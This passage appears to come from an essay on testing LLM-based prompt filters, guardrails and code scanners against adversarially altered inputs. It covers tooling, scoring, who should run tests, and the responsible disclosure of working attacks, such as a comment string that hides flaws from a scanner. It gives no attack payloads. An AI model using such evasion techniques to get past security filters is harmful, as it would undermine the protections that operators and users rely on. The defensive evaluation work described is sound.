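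There is a strong case for extending existing tools to test text filters. An operator could generate variants with TextAttack, have people check a sample, and run everything through Inspect with a label that links each variant to its original. A short script could then calculate the flips, the complete resistance and the false-positive rates. This add-on would need maintenance whenever Inspect or TextAttack changed, but a new package would need more, and PromptBench was archived despite Microsoft's backing.

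Supporters of extensions tend to understate the risk of misleading results. A scanner that scores refusals will produce a plausible failure rate for a filter even if the number is meaningless, and an inexperienced user may not notice. Agents complicate testing further, for example with memory that persists between sessions. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, examines how well PyRIT supports tests of agents.

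The case for a new testing tool is strongest for code scanners. TextAttack's edits would break most programs, and the CyberSecEval version that Brokman and colleagues tested checks whether a model writes insecure code, not whether it finds flaws. A new tool would have to edit several programming languages without changing what a program does, build the result and rerun an exploit. AFCRA-Bench already applies the exploit rule to its own cases, so developers would have a starting point. Even for code scanners, adding a component to an existing framework to produce and check altered code might be enough.

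### Who should run the tests

The vendor of a security tool can run the most demanding tests because it has the model's weights and can search directly for damaging input changes, but it has a reason to publish only favourable results. The operator knows what normal traffic looks like and which mistakes do the most harm, and is the only party that can test the tool with its final settings. Operators rarely have time to compare ten products, so an independent laboratory is most useful for making those comparisons.

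Virus Bulletin has long compared spam filters on live mail, and its method offers a template for testing security tools built on language models. Each product's score is its catch rate minus five times its weighted false-positive rate. A filter that catches 99.5% of spam with a weighted false-positive rate of 0.1% scores 99.0. The penalty prevents a product from winning by blocking everything. A laboratory could extend such a test by sending altered copies of the threats each product caught, along with altered harmless mail.

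Buyers of prompt filters and LLM-based code scanners seem to have no equally established source of test results. Academic studies, such as the test of six guardrails by Hackett and colleagues, usually examine each product once, and vendors can change a hosted product a week later. Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing test results. Before signing a contract, large buyers could ask for the right to test the product and publish the results.

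### How much to publish

Public test sets let buyers check a vendor's claims and researchers find mistakes in the labels. Developers can also train on these test sets, and the retraining experiment with PIDS-Bench showed how misleading the resulting scores can be.

A laboratory can publish its method, its variant generator, the results for each type of change and a sample of the inputs, while keeping the other inputs private. It can also publish a checksum of the private file before testing to prove that it didn't swap the inputs after seeing the results.

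However, test inputs don't stay private once testing begins, because a hosted product receives every input and the vendor may store it. The laboratory therefore needs new inputs for each round. Microsoft's PromptBench generates some of its test questions during the test run for a similar reason. For security tests, people would have to check the new threats and variants each time, which makes frequent rounds expensive.

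Publishing a working attack requires more caution than publishing an ordinary test item. If a short string in a comment hides most flaws from a popular code scanner, publishing it immediately would help attackers more than buyers. The laboratory can report the string to the vendor, publish the success rate and the type of change, and release the string after a fix or an agreed deadline. Without a deadline, the vendor could delay the fix indefinitely while customers relied on the scanner.
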